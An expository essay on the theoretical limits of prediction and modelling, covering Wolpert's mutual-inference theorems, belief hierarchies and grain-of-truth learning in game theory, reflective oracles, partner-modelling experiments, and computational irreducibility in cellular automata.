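Wolpert's theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other, so that choosing a question for Alice never limits which question Bob can get. Suppose that two such devices did infer each other. Device 1 would have a setting $x_1$ that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$, because it needs one for the question "Will device 2 say yes?" Device 2 would have a setting $x_2$ that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$, because it needs one for the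 question "Will device 1 say no?" Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both settings, and in that history

$$Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1,$$

which is impossible.

This result is broader than the one about a single device. The question Alice fails on is now an ordinary fact about someone else, and she fails on it only if Bob can infer her answer. One of the two can still infer the other.

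The proof fails if the devices are not distinguishable. Suppose a single switch sets the questions for both Alice and Bob. In the first position, each must answer whether the other will say yes, and in the second, whether the other will say no. Both are right if their answers always match in the first position and always differ in the second. Each then infers the other, because the switch never gives one of them the "yes" question and the other the "no" question.

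Wolpert also shows that three devices can infer one another in a ring, even if every pair is distinguishable. Suppose Alice predicts Bob, Bob predicts Carol and Carol predicts Alice. A correct answer to "Will they say yes?" matches the other person's answer, and a correct answer to "Will they say no?" is its opposite. Following the answers round the ring must lead back to Alice's original answer, so all three can be right only if an even number of them get the "no" question. Any two of them can still get either question, as long as the third person's question makes the number even. If all three questions can vary freely, the ring is impossible too.

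Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can work out how another would answer under any setting, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's program. Device 1 strongly infers device 2 if, for each setting of device 2 and each question about its answer, device 1 has a setting that forces device 2 into that setting and guarantees a correct answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. If device 2 could infer device 1 at all, it would have a setting at which their answers always differ. But if device 1 strongly inferred device 2, it could force device 2 into that setting while guaranteeing that their answers match, which is a contradiction.

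It follows that a universe contains at most one device that can strongly infer all the others. Wolpert suggests, "somewhat tongue in cheek", that his results could be called a monotheism theorem. He regards a device as having free will, in a limited sense, if the settings of the other devices don't restrict its own. At most one device with this kind of free will can predict all the others with guaranteed accuracy. The same limits apply to control, which he defines as forcing a quantity to take a chosen value and answering correctly about it. No device can control its own answer, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other.

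Strong inference also provides a way to compare how hard different quantities are to infer. The length of a setting is the negative logarithm of the share of possible histories that have that setting, so a setting that occurs in one history in eight has a length of 3 bits. The inference complexity of a quantity is the sum, over all its probes, of the length of the shortest setting that guarantees a correct answer. If there are two probes and the shortest setting for each is 3 bits long, the inference complexity is 6 bits. Kolmogorov complexity depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. Inference complexity also depends on the choice of device, but if a universe contains a device that can strongly infer all the others and weakly infer every quantity of interest, it is the only such device and therefore the natural choice.

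Two devices may not even have all the questions they would need about each other. Suppose each device keeps track of which question it is answering, and the first has $n$ possible questions. Each can be answered "yes" or "no", so the first device has $2n$ possible combinations of question and answer. The second device needs at least $2n$ questions to cover them all, which gives it at least $4n$ combinations of its own. The first would then need at least $4n$ questions to cover those, but it has only $n$. So unless the number of possible questions is infinite, at least one device has no question about some combination in the other.

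### How accurate can both devices be?

These theorems concern guaranteed correctness. Being right nearly all the time would be enough for most purposes, so Wolpert adds a probability for each history and defines the accuracy with which a device infers $\Gamma$ as

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{|\Gamma(U)|}\sum_{f}\max_{x}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y f(\Gamma)\mid X=x\,\big].$$

Here $|\Gamma(U)|$ is the number of possible values of $\Gamma$, and the sum runs over its probes. The product $Y f(\Gamma)$ is $+1$ when the answer is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. The device uses its best setting for each question, and the formula averages over the questions. For a yes-or-no quantity, a device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and guessing gives an accuracy of 0. A device that is right three times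 in four on both questions scores 1/2.

When two devices predict each other, the score has a simple meaning. Device 1 answers "Will device 2 say yes?" correctly when the two answers agree, and "Will device 2 say no?" correctly when they differ. If it has only two settings, $+1$ and $-1$, its accuracy is the difference that its setting makes to the probability of agreement:

$$\epsilon_1 = \big|P(\text{agree}\mid X_1=+1) - P(\text{agree}\mid X_1=-1)\big|.$$

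Now suppose that two independent tosses of a fair coin decide the settings. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability of agreement when device 1 is at $+1$ and device 2 at $-1$, and define $p_{++}$, $p_{-+}$ and $p_{--}$ in the same way. With $A = p_{++}-p_{--}$ and $B = p_{+-}-p_{-+}$, the accuracies are $\epsilon_1 = |A+B|/2$ and $\epsilon_2 = |A-B|/2$. Their product is

$$\epsilon_1\epsilon_2 = \frac{|A^2-B^2|}{4} \le \frac14,$$

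because $A$ and $B$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$. The same expressions also show that the two accuracies can never add up to more than 1.

Two cases show how the devices can share the available accuracy. In the first, whether the answers agree depends only on device 1's setting. In the second, the answers agree only when both devices are set to $+1$.

| Settings of devices 1 and 2 | Setting 1 alone decides | Both must be +1 |
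|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | agree | agree |
| +1 and −1 | agree | differ |
| −1 and +1 | differ | differ |
| −1 and −1 | differ | differ |
| Accuracy of device 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy of device 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Product | 0 | 1/4 |

If device 1's setting alone decides whether the two answers agree, device 1 is always right. This could happen if device 2 tosses a coin for its answer and device 1 sees the result before answering. Device 2's setting then makes no difference to whether the answers agree, so device 2 does no better than guessing. If the answers agree only when both settings are $+1$, each device is always right about whether the other will say no, but is right only half the time about whether the other will say yes.

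Wolpert notes that this limit on a product resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He doesn't claim a closer connection, since his theory doesn't yet include distance or time.

The limit of 1/4 depends heavily on how the settings are chosen. Wolpert proves that if the settings are distinguishable but not independent, both accuracies can come as close to 1 as we like. In his construction the answers again agree only when both settings are $+1$. If that combination occurs 94 per cent of the time and the other three occur 2 per cent of the time each, each device has an accuracy of about 0.98.

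Statistical independence alone doesn't restore a strong limit, although he presents it as the condition that does. Suppose that the settings are independent but each is $+1$ with probability 0.96. His general formula then gives both devices an accuracy of 0.96 for the same pattern of answers, and the product is 0.92. The devices can't both be right when one gets the "yes" question and the other gets the "no" question. This happens half the time with fair coin tosses, but less than 8 per cent of the time with these settings. How much two predictors limit each other's accuracy therefore depends on how often they face clashing questions.

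Wolpert wants to measure whether a device's own answer is correct. He rejects mutual information as a measure of accuracy because it ignores what the answers mean and measures only how much someone could learn from them. A forecaster who says "rain" before every dry day and "dry" before every rainy day is always wrong. But if rainy and dry days are equally common, these forecasts carry 1 bit of information about the weather, the most a yes-or-no forecast can carry, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse them and always be right.

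### Is weak inference the right standard?

The theorem about a single device relies on a question designed to defeat that device, which is the obvious objection to it. Wolpert accepts that the question is matched to the device, and that the limit often doesn't matter because people seldom need a device that can infer everything. The proof is related to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). It proves that there is a gap, but not that the gap is large.

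The gap can be tiny. Suppose a universe has ten possible histories and a device has a different setting in each. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign a yes or a no to the ten histories, or 1,022 without the two that give every history the same value. The device weakly infers 1,020 of these quantities, all except its own answer and the reverse of that answer, because every other quantity matches the device's answer in at least one history and differs from it in at least one.

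This example also shows how loose the definition is. Each setting occurs in only one history, so setting up the device determines everything that will ever happen, and the device has to be right in only that one history. Wolpert lists other ways in which the definition is loose. It doesn't require the device to have any information about which question it is answering, and it counts answers that are right by accident. A device may be able to answer "Is it red?" and "Is it blue?" without being able to answer "Is it red or blue?"

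A loose definition strengthens an impossibility theorem, because a device that can't meet it can't meet a stricter one that includes it. But the definition is much less useful for showing that something does contain a model. An online commentary on Wolpert's 2017 paper gives the example of a home video camera recording someone's face. An outside analyst could treat the brightness of one pixel as the question "Is this person's sleepiness at this level?" and define the camera's answer as "yes" whenever an expert looking at the picture would agree. By Wolpert's definition, the camera infers how sleepy the person is, even though all the interpretation happens in the analyst's definition of an answer. The commentary suggests considering how complicated a calculation is needed to read the answer off the device.

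The definition is too strict in other respects. A smoke alarm that sounds exactly when there is smoke doesn't weakly infer smoke, because it has no setting in which it sounds exactly when there is none. Wolpert could reply that the device should include a person who hears the alarm and can answer either "Is there smoke?" or "Is there no smoke?" But he acknowledges that many of his results depend on this "seemingly innocuous" requirement to answer several questions. Two identical computers that run the same program in step always give the same answer. If we ask each only whether the other will say yes, and treat their shared output as the reply, both are always right. Many people would call that mutual prediction, but it doesn't meet the definition, because neither computer can answer whether the other will say no.

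The required guarantee is also strict, because a single exception among billions of histories breaks it. Two devices that are each right 98 per cent of the time fail to infer each other in Wolpert's sense, although most forecasters would consider that accuracy excellent.

### From inference to knowledge

Someone who knows that the sky is blue can say so, but a device can weakly infer the colour of the sky without ever naming it. It may only ever say, correctly, that the sky isn't green or isn't red. In 2017 Wolpert added conditions to turn inference into what he calls physical knowledge. Let $W$ be a set of histories, such as all those in which the sky over Greenwich is blue at a certain time. A device knows that the sky is blue over $W$ if it has a setting for each possible colour that meets these conditions:

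- With these settings, its answers are correct in every possible history, including those outside $W$.
- The setting for blue occurs in at least one history in $W$, and whenever it occurs in $W$ the device answers yes.
- The setting for each other colour also occurs in at least one history in $W$, and whenever it occurs in $W$ the device answers no.

This definition avoids logical omniscience, a well-known problem in the logic of knowledge. Standard theories treat an agent as knowing whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, so the agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If someone told the agent the product of two huge primes, it would immediately know the two primes.

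For Wolpert, an agent knows something only if it can answer questions about it. He gives the example of a thermometer that someone can set to check whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees Celsius. On a ten-degree day, the thermometer can know in this sense that the temperature is ten, but it may not be able to know that the temperature is above freezing. When it reports "not ten", the temperature could be five degrees or minus five, so that report can't show whether it is above freezing. A person who reads "ten" can infer that the temperature is above freezing, but the thermometer doesn't do that reasoning.

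Physical knowledge requires weak inference, so the earlier limits on inference also apply to knowledge. For every device, there is some quantity whose value it can never know, and of any two distinguishable devices, at least one can never know the other's answer.

Wolpert also wants to avoid saying that a rock on the Moon knows whether it is in sunlight just because its temperature depends on sunlight. He argues that a rock can't answer questions, but his conditions don't restrict what counts as a question or an answer. Suppose the rock is warm in sunlight and cold in shade, and a pebble may lie to its left or right in either case. Let "left" stand for the question "Is the rock in sunlight?" and "right" for "Is the rock in shade?" Let the answer be "yes" if the pebble is on the left and the rock is warm, or if the pebble is on the right and the rock is cold, and "no" otherwise. These answers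 are always correct, and over the sunlit histories they meet all three conditions, so the rock and pebble together count as knowing that the rock is in sunlight. Reading off the answer takes only a trivial calculation, so a limit on complexity wouldn't exclude this case either.

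## Can rational players and human partners fully predict each other?

Wolpert's devices either guarantee a right answer or fail. People can rarely guarantee anything about each other, so they estimate probabilities and revise them as they learn. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has theorems about whether one theory can include every belief two players might hold about each other, and whether those beliefs become accurate if the players interact repeatedly.

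### Beliefs about beliefs

Ann and Bob each have to decide whether to open an ice-cream stall on the same small beach tomorrow. Ann needs to predict both the weather and Bob's decision, which depends on what he believes about the weather and about her. She therefore needs a belief about his beliefs, which include beliefs about hers, and so on. This infinite series is called a belief hierarchy.

In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi proposed summing up everything a player believes in a single label, the player's type. A type is a belief about the facts and about the other players' types. Suppose that sun and rain are equally likely and that Ann and Bob read different forecasts. Each forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Ann then has two possible types, "read sun" and "read rain", and so does Bob. If Ann read sun, her beliefs begin like this:

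- She gives sun a probability of 0.8.
- Bob also read sun if both forecasts are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. So she gives a probability of 0.68 to his being 80 per cent sure of sun, and 0.32 to his being only 20 per cent sure.
- If Bob read sun, he gives a probability of 0.68 to her having read sun, and if he read rain, 0.32. On average, she expects him to give it $0.68^2 + 0.32^2 = 0.565$.

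Every further level follows in the same way, so a short description of four types determines infinitely many levels of belief without listing them, much as a quine avoids an infinite regress.

The example allows Ann only two of the countless hierarchies that she might have. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that one consistent space of types can hold the whole hierarchy. If $S$ is the set of possible facts, $T$ a player's set of types and $\Delta$ the set of all probability distributions over something, then

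$$T_{\text{Ann}} \cong \Delta(S \times T_{\text{Bob}}), \qquad T_{\text{Bob}} \cong \Delta(S \times T_{\text{Ann}}).$$

Each of Ann's types matches exactly one distribution over the facts and Bob's types, and every such distribution has a matching type. Mertens and Zamir also proved that a model with finitely many states can approximate any such game. *The bayesian formulation of incomplete information* extends the construction to many more kinds of sets of facts.

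### A belief that no model has room for

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, seem to prove the opposite. They show that every belief model of a certain kind has a hole, and they start from this sentence:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

In these models, a player "assumes" only their strongest belief about the other player, from which all their other beliefs about that player follow. Each state of a player rules out some states of the other player and leaves the rest possible. Suppose Bob thinks Ann could be in state 1 or 2 and rules out every other state. He believes that she is in state 1, 2 or 3, because that covers every state he considers possible, but he assumes only that she is in state 1 or 2. An assumption is wrong if the other player is in a state it rules out.

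Let $D$ be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The sentence then becomes "Ann believes that Bob assumes $D$". So Bob assumes $D$ in every state of his that Ann considers possible, and there must be at least one such state. Is $D$ true?

- Suppose it is. Then Bob's assumption is right in every state that Ann considers possible, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong. That makes $D$ false.
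- Suppose it isn't. Then Bob's assumption is wrong in every state that Ann considers possible, so she does believe that it is wrong. That makes $D$ true.

So no state of Ann can fit the sentence. Brandenburger and Keisler compare the result to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Adding players doesn't remove the contradiction. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) gives a version for any number of players, in which the first believes that the second believes, and so on up to the last, who assumes rather than believes.

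A belief model is complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player holds in some state, the other player has a state that assumes it. If the language could pick out every set of states, counting alone would rule this out for finite models. If Ann had two states, Bob would need at least three, one to assume each non-empty set of hers. Ann would then need at least seven, and so on. (One state each would satisfy the count, but the definition in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) requires each player to rule something out.) The theorem also covers infinite models and needs only a few statements, including $D$ and some others that deal with models in which $D$ is never true. All of them are in the first-order language of the model, which can express who considers what possible and combine such claims with words like "not", "and" and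 "every".

### Why both theorems hold

Mertens and Zamir's space has a type for every probability distribution, whereas Brandenburger and Keisler require a state for every statement that the language can express. These requirements differ because many sets are not the exact range of possibilities of any distribution.

We can define what a player considers possible as the smallest closed set that has probability 1, where a closed set is one that includes its own boundary. If we draw a number evenly from between 0 and 1, that set is the whole interval with both ends, and no distribution gives the interval without its ends. We apply this definition to $D$ in Mertens and Zamir's space, assuming a finite number of basic facts for simplicity. If $D$ were closed, some type of Bob would assume it and some type of Ann would be certain that Bob had that type, and the contradiction would follow. So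 $D$ is not closed and no type of Bob assumes it, which leaves a hole even though no probability distribution is missing.

A language that can't express $D$ avoids the problem. According to *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), the contradiction arises when the language includes everything definable in first-order terms, and Brandenburger and Keisler found complete models for some other cases. On their interpretation, players who have the same tools as the analyst studying them can think about some statements that they can't assume.

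Even with probabilities, "complete" has more than one meaning. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) discusses type spaces that contain every possible belief about the other players' types but not every possible hierarchy. This can happen because a space can contain every belief about the types it has and still lack some types. Amanda Friedenberg and H. Jerome Keisler found that in one such space, many games have no state in which the players are rational and commonly believe that they are. A theorist who used only that space could wrongly conclude that such players are impossible, when they are only missing from that space.

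### Learning to predict an opponent

Players can hold false beliefs even in a space that contains every possible belief. They have to learn to make their beliefs accurate, and the standard setting for this is a repeated game in which they see each other's moves. A strategy gives a player's next move, or the probability of each possible move, after any history of play.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving the others' true strategies some probability, however small. They called this a grain of truth. The players must also know their own payoffs and choose the best strategy given their beliefs. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

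The guarantee on Bayesian forecasts described earlier explains why a grain of truth is enough. Ann's total loss is at most a fixed number of bits more than that of someone who knew Bob's strategy, so her average excess loss per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

Predicting Bob is difficult because he chooses his strategy in response to his beliefs about Ann, just as she chooses hers in response to her beliefs about him. If both draw their hypotheses from the same class of strategies, the class has to contain the best replies to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that every strategy in the class cooperates until some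 fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of these strategies has no fixed round and never defects first. Whatever Ann believes about which strategy Bob is using, her best reply is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, best replies can fall outside it. This is typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about.

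### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if the faces match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. If Ann could predict Bob's choice, she would match it, and if Bob could predict Ann's, he would show the opposite face. They can't both predict correctly, for the same reason that two of Wolpert's distinguishable devices can't infer each other.

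In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose their moves by tossing a fair coin. Even a player who knows the other's strategy perfectly still has 1 bit of uncertainty about each move. Kalai and Lehrer use "learning to predict" to mean getting the probabilities right, which both players can do at once.

Getting there is harder. In 1997 John Nachbar showed that, in a repeated game like this one, four reasonable-looking conditions can't all hold. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them roughly as follows:

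- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict any strategy in the class.
- *Symmetry*: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple variations of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- *Purity*: for every strategy in the class that uses chance, the class has one without chance that makes only moves to which the first gives a reasonable probability.
- *Consistency*: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

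Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. By consistency and purity, the class contains a strategy that works well for Ann and involves no randomness. By symmetry, it also contains one that lets Bob work out what Ann will show and show the opposite. If Bob uses it, Ann loses every round. But by learnability she comes to predict his moves, and a good reply would then win.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle, which Wyeth and colleagues also explain. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Suppose that random changes to the payoffs leave Ann with 1.003 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob will show heads with a probability of exactly $1/2.003$, or about 0.49925. If she thinks the probability is 0.4993, she always shows heads. If the changes come from a continuous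 range, the probability that a player's beliefs ever make them exactly indifferent is zero, so neither player randomises. The players therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to take advantage of correct predictions.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Leike and colleagues restore the grain of truth with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benya Fallenstein and others had introduced the year before. A program can ask the oracle whether some program $T$, given input $x$, will output 1 with a probability above $p$. What makes this difficult is that $T$ may consult the oracle too, so the oracle has to be right about programs that depend on its own answers. If $P_T(1 \mid x)$ is the probability that $T$ outputs 1, the rules are:

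$$P_T(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is yes}, \qquad P_T(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer is no}.$$

In all other cases, the oracle may return any answer, including a random one. This happens when the probability is exactly $p$, and can also happen when $T$ sometimes runs forever without an output.

A program can query an oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Similarly, the contrary child with the two doors can defeat any forecast of a particular door, but not a forecast of "50–50" when the forecaster tosses a coin to decide what to tell her.

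The same device produces best replies. If $V_H$ and $V_T$ are the values that Ann expects from heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1, she asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_H - V_T + 1)/2$ does so with probability above $p = 1/2$. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.4, the program's probability is 0.6, so the oracle must return yes and she shows heads. If the two values are equal, either face is a best reply, and the oracle's randomness determines how often she shows each. Because the randomness comes from the oracle, both players can show each face half the time without having any reason of their own to do so.

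A program with access to the oracle can carry out every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about everything in this larger class of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues explain how the class avoids the earlier obstacles. It violates Nachbar's purity condition because some of its strategies randomize in a way that no deterministic strategy in the class can follow round after round. Foster and Young's argument fails because the framework excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can influence players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

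However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can print a series of guesses that converge on its answers. But nobody running the program can tell when a guess has become good enough. The players also have to share the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that assumption for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that members of a common culture might come close to sharing one.

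A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the players also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are in. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Bob always shows heads, so she wins two rounds in three and he wins the other. Each could win every round by adapting to the other's pattern, but each started out nearly certain that any departure from routine would mean zero reward forever. Neither tests that belief, so they never discover that it is false. Thompson sampling solves this. A player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough that the probability that they are playing nearly best replies approaches 1, but they typically don't learn to predict what would have happened after moves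 that nobody made.

The 2016 paper dealt mainly with unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, say that it did not formulate or prove a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a solution for known repeated games and drop the earlier claim that players must know the others are Bayesian.

### Agents that predict themselves

The players in these models have beliefs about everyone else's strategy but usually take their own as known. Wyeth and colleagues also consider an agent that is unsure of its own future moves and predicts them. They use a reflective oracle to make the agent's beliefs about itself consistent.

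*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google, bases its theory on agents that predict their own actions together with what they will observe. Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. If an agent gives the true universe some probability from the start, its predictions converge on the true probabilities, even while other agents are learning too. The paper again uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition for a class that includes every computable universe. These agents make consistent predictions of each other at every level of the belief hierarchy.

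Each hypothesis covers both the agent and its surroundings, so the agent can learn about others by learning about itself. The agents favour universes with short descriptions. Leaving aside the rest of the universe, describing two agents' 1,000-bit programs takes at least 2,000 bits if the programs have nothing in common, but may take only a little over 1,000 if they are identical. Each agent therefore starts with some expectation that others resemble it, and uses its own behaviour to predict theirs.

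This affects decisions as well as forecasts. Suppose two copies of the same program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. In classical game theory, each should defect because its choice has no effect on the other's. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same way, so it cooperates. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that is rational, and consistent prediction doesn't settle the dispute. In the long run, these agents come close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with other agents' choices.

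### How accurately do partners model each other?

People have no oracle, and real partners manage with much less than a full hierarchy. Pierre Dillenbourg, who studies how people learn together, and his colleagues write $M(A,B,X)$ for A's model of B with respect to X, which might be B's knowledge, feelings or plans, and $M^\circ(A,B,X)$ for the accuracy of that model. The models can nest, so that $M(A,B,M(B,A,X))$ is A's model of B's model of A. Dillenbourg and his colleagues don't assume people keep track of all this in detail. One default rule that saves effort is to assume a partner agrees unless he says otherwise.

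*The Symmetry of Partner Modelling* (Dillenbourg, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether accuracy depends on the skill of the person doing the modelling, on how clear the other person makes things, or on how well the two interact. Strangers paired at random have no reason to be equally skilled, so if $M^\circ(A,B)$ and $M^\circ(B,A)$ rise and fall together, skill alone can't explain the accuracy. The researchers looked for this symmetry in five experiments that they and others had run for different purposes.

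| Task | People | What each person judged, and against what | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting ore in a 3D space game | 36, in pairs of strangers | What the partner intended to do, against the partner's own answers during play | r = 0.38, significant |
| 2. Hunting a virtual object across a campus | 90 students, in threes who knew each other | The partners' routes, drawn afterwards, against recorded routes | r = 0.41, significant |
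| 3. Mapping the arguments about adoption by gay couples | 60 students, in threes who knew each other | The partners' emotions on 18 seven-point scales, against self-ratings | No coefficient: average difference in accuracy 0.40, against 0.54 for random ratings, significant |
| 4. Drawing a concept map about neurons | 58 students, in pairs of strangers | The partner's knowledge, against a test | r = 0.26, not significant (0.43 and significant if both had read the same text, 0.13 and not significant if not) |
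| 5. The same task, with or without a display of the partner's earlier test scores | 64 students, in pairs of strangers | The partner's knowledge, against a test | r = 0.05, not significant |

Dillenbourg and colleagues count this as symmetry in four studies out of five, which is a little generous because the fourth shows it in only one of its two conditions. *Partner Modeling Is Mutual* (Sangin, Nova and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper on the first two experiments, concluded that partners build their models of each other jointly. Dillenbourg and colleagues are more cautious. The coefficients for the first two studies are intraclass correlations, which estimate the share of variation in accuracy that lies between pairs rather than within them. A value of 0.38 leaves 62 per cent within pairs, where individual skill could still matter.

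Within the groups of three in the campus game, two people's accuracy about the same third person was correlated (r = 0.43), as was one person's accuracy about two different partners (r = 0.30). The first result suggests that some people or groups are easier to model, and the second that some people are better modellers. In the study of emotions, only the second correlation was significant. Skill at modelling others also seems separate from self-knowledge. In the fourth study, people who judged their own knowledge well were no better at judging their partner's (r = 0.05).

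Symmetry can also arise without any joint modelling. Suppose Ann rates her calmness at 5 and Bob rates his at 3. If each assumes the other feels the same, both are wrong by 2 points. Partners who project their own feelings onto each other will therefore look perfectly symmetrical on the third study's measure, and something similar could happen with intentions or knowledge. Projection is less likely to explain the symmetry in the campus game, where the three players usually took different routes, but a group with a simple search plan would have taken routes that were easier for everyone to remember.

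More information about a partner didn't always improve the models. In the campus game, players who could see their partners' positions on a live map remembered their routes less well than players who couldn't, apparently because players without the map wrote each other more notes. In the third study, adding video didn't make people better at judging emotions. The average error was 1.25 points with video and 1.09 without it, but the difference was not quite significant. In the fifth study, seeing the partner's earlier test scores did improve estimates of what the partner knew. It may also have removed the symmetry, since each person could rely on the display instead of the conversation.

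Accuracy also mattered more for some tasks than for others. Pairs with better models of each other scored higher in the space game (r = 0.42), but the link was weak in the campus game (r = 0.15). Such pairs also learned more in the fifth study, but there was no link in the fourth, although the two studies used almost the same task.

The re-analysis has limits that Dillenbourg and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the question after the experiments were over, and correlations don't show causation. Asking people about their partner during a task makes them pay more attention to the partner, while asking afterwards relies on memory. Each study also measured accuracy differently, so the five results can't be averaged. Pooling people from different conditions may have raised some correlations, because a tool that helps or hinders both partners makes their accuracies move together. In the space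 game, the correlation was 0.44 without the tool that showed the partner's position and 0.24 with it, with only about nine pairs in each condition.

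## Does complexity itself put a complete model out of reach?

The limits discussed so far arise because the modeller is part of the target system, or because the target models the modeller in return. Neither applies to someone watching a pattern spread across a computer screen. Some researchers argue that complex systems resist complete modelling even from outside, because no model can reach the outcome faster than the system itself, because a small error in the equations ruins a forecast, because no single model includes all the others, or because natural systems have no clear boundaries.

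### Systems that nobody can outrun

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, based the first of these arguments on cellular automata, the grids of cells that von Neumann used for his self-copying machine. The simplest kind is a single row of cells, each white (0) or black (1). At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight new colours as a binary number.

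Wolfram also sorted the rules into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, and class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random, and class 4 rules produce structures that move and interact in complicated ways. From computer experiments, he conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, which means that no method of finding the row after a million steps is much faster than working through all of them. The 24-hour clock is reducible, because a single division gives its reading after a million steps. He suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model.

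A model of an irreducible system can still be complete. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting row, yet eight bits specify it. Those eight bits and the starting row form a model that omits nothing and matches its target exactly at every step. The model provides no shortcut, so the work of forecasting grows in proportion to the number of steps forecast, even on a faster computer.

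### Exact models of part of the pattern

Even the lack of a shortcut may matter less than it seems, because people seldom want to know the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for simplified versions of all 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell. They then searched for a rule that the coarse cells follow exactly, with one coarse step for every $N$ steps of the original. This is the commuting condition with no error allowed. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes.

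Rule 146, which belongs to class 3, shows how a messy system can have a simple exact model. Under this rule, a cell turns black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if the cell itself is white and exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Otherwise it turns white. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five black cells in a row, so solid black stretches lose a cell at each end at every step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. If we group the cells in threes and call a block black only when all three of its cells are black, a block is black three steps later exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which belongs to class 1.

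This model leaves out any detail narrower than three cells. If coin tosses decide the starting colours, a block of three cells has a 1 in 8 chance of being all black. Three steps later the chance is 1 in 512, because nine cells in a row must have started black. The coarse model soon predicts, correctly, that almost every block is "not all black", while the detailed pattern still looks random.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), distinguishes two kinds of lost detail. Some differences between blocks die out after a few steps, so merging those blocks loses nothing in the long run. With blocks of six cells, rule 146 has 64 possible blocks, including two such pairs. Merging each pair leaves an exact model with 62 states per coarse cell. Other differences spread through the detailed pattern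 without limit but never show up in the coarse one. Coarse-graining rule 146 into rule 128 discards differences of this second kind, and a complex rule can be turned into a simple one only by discarding such differences.

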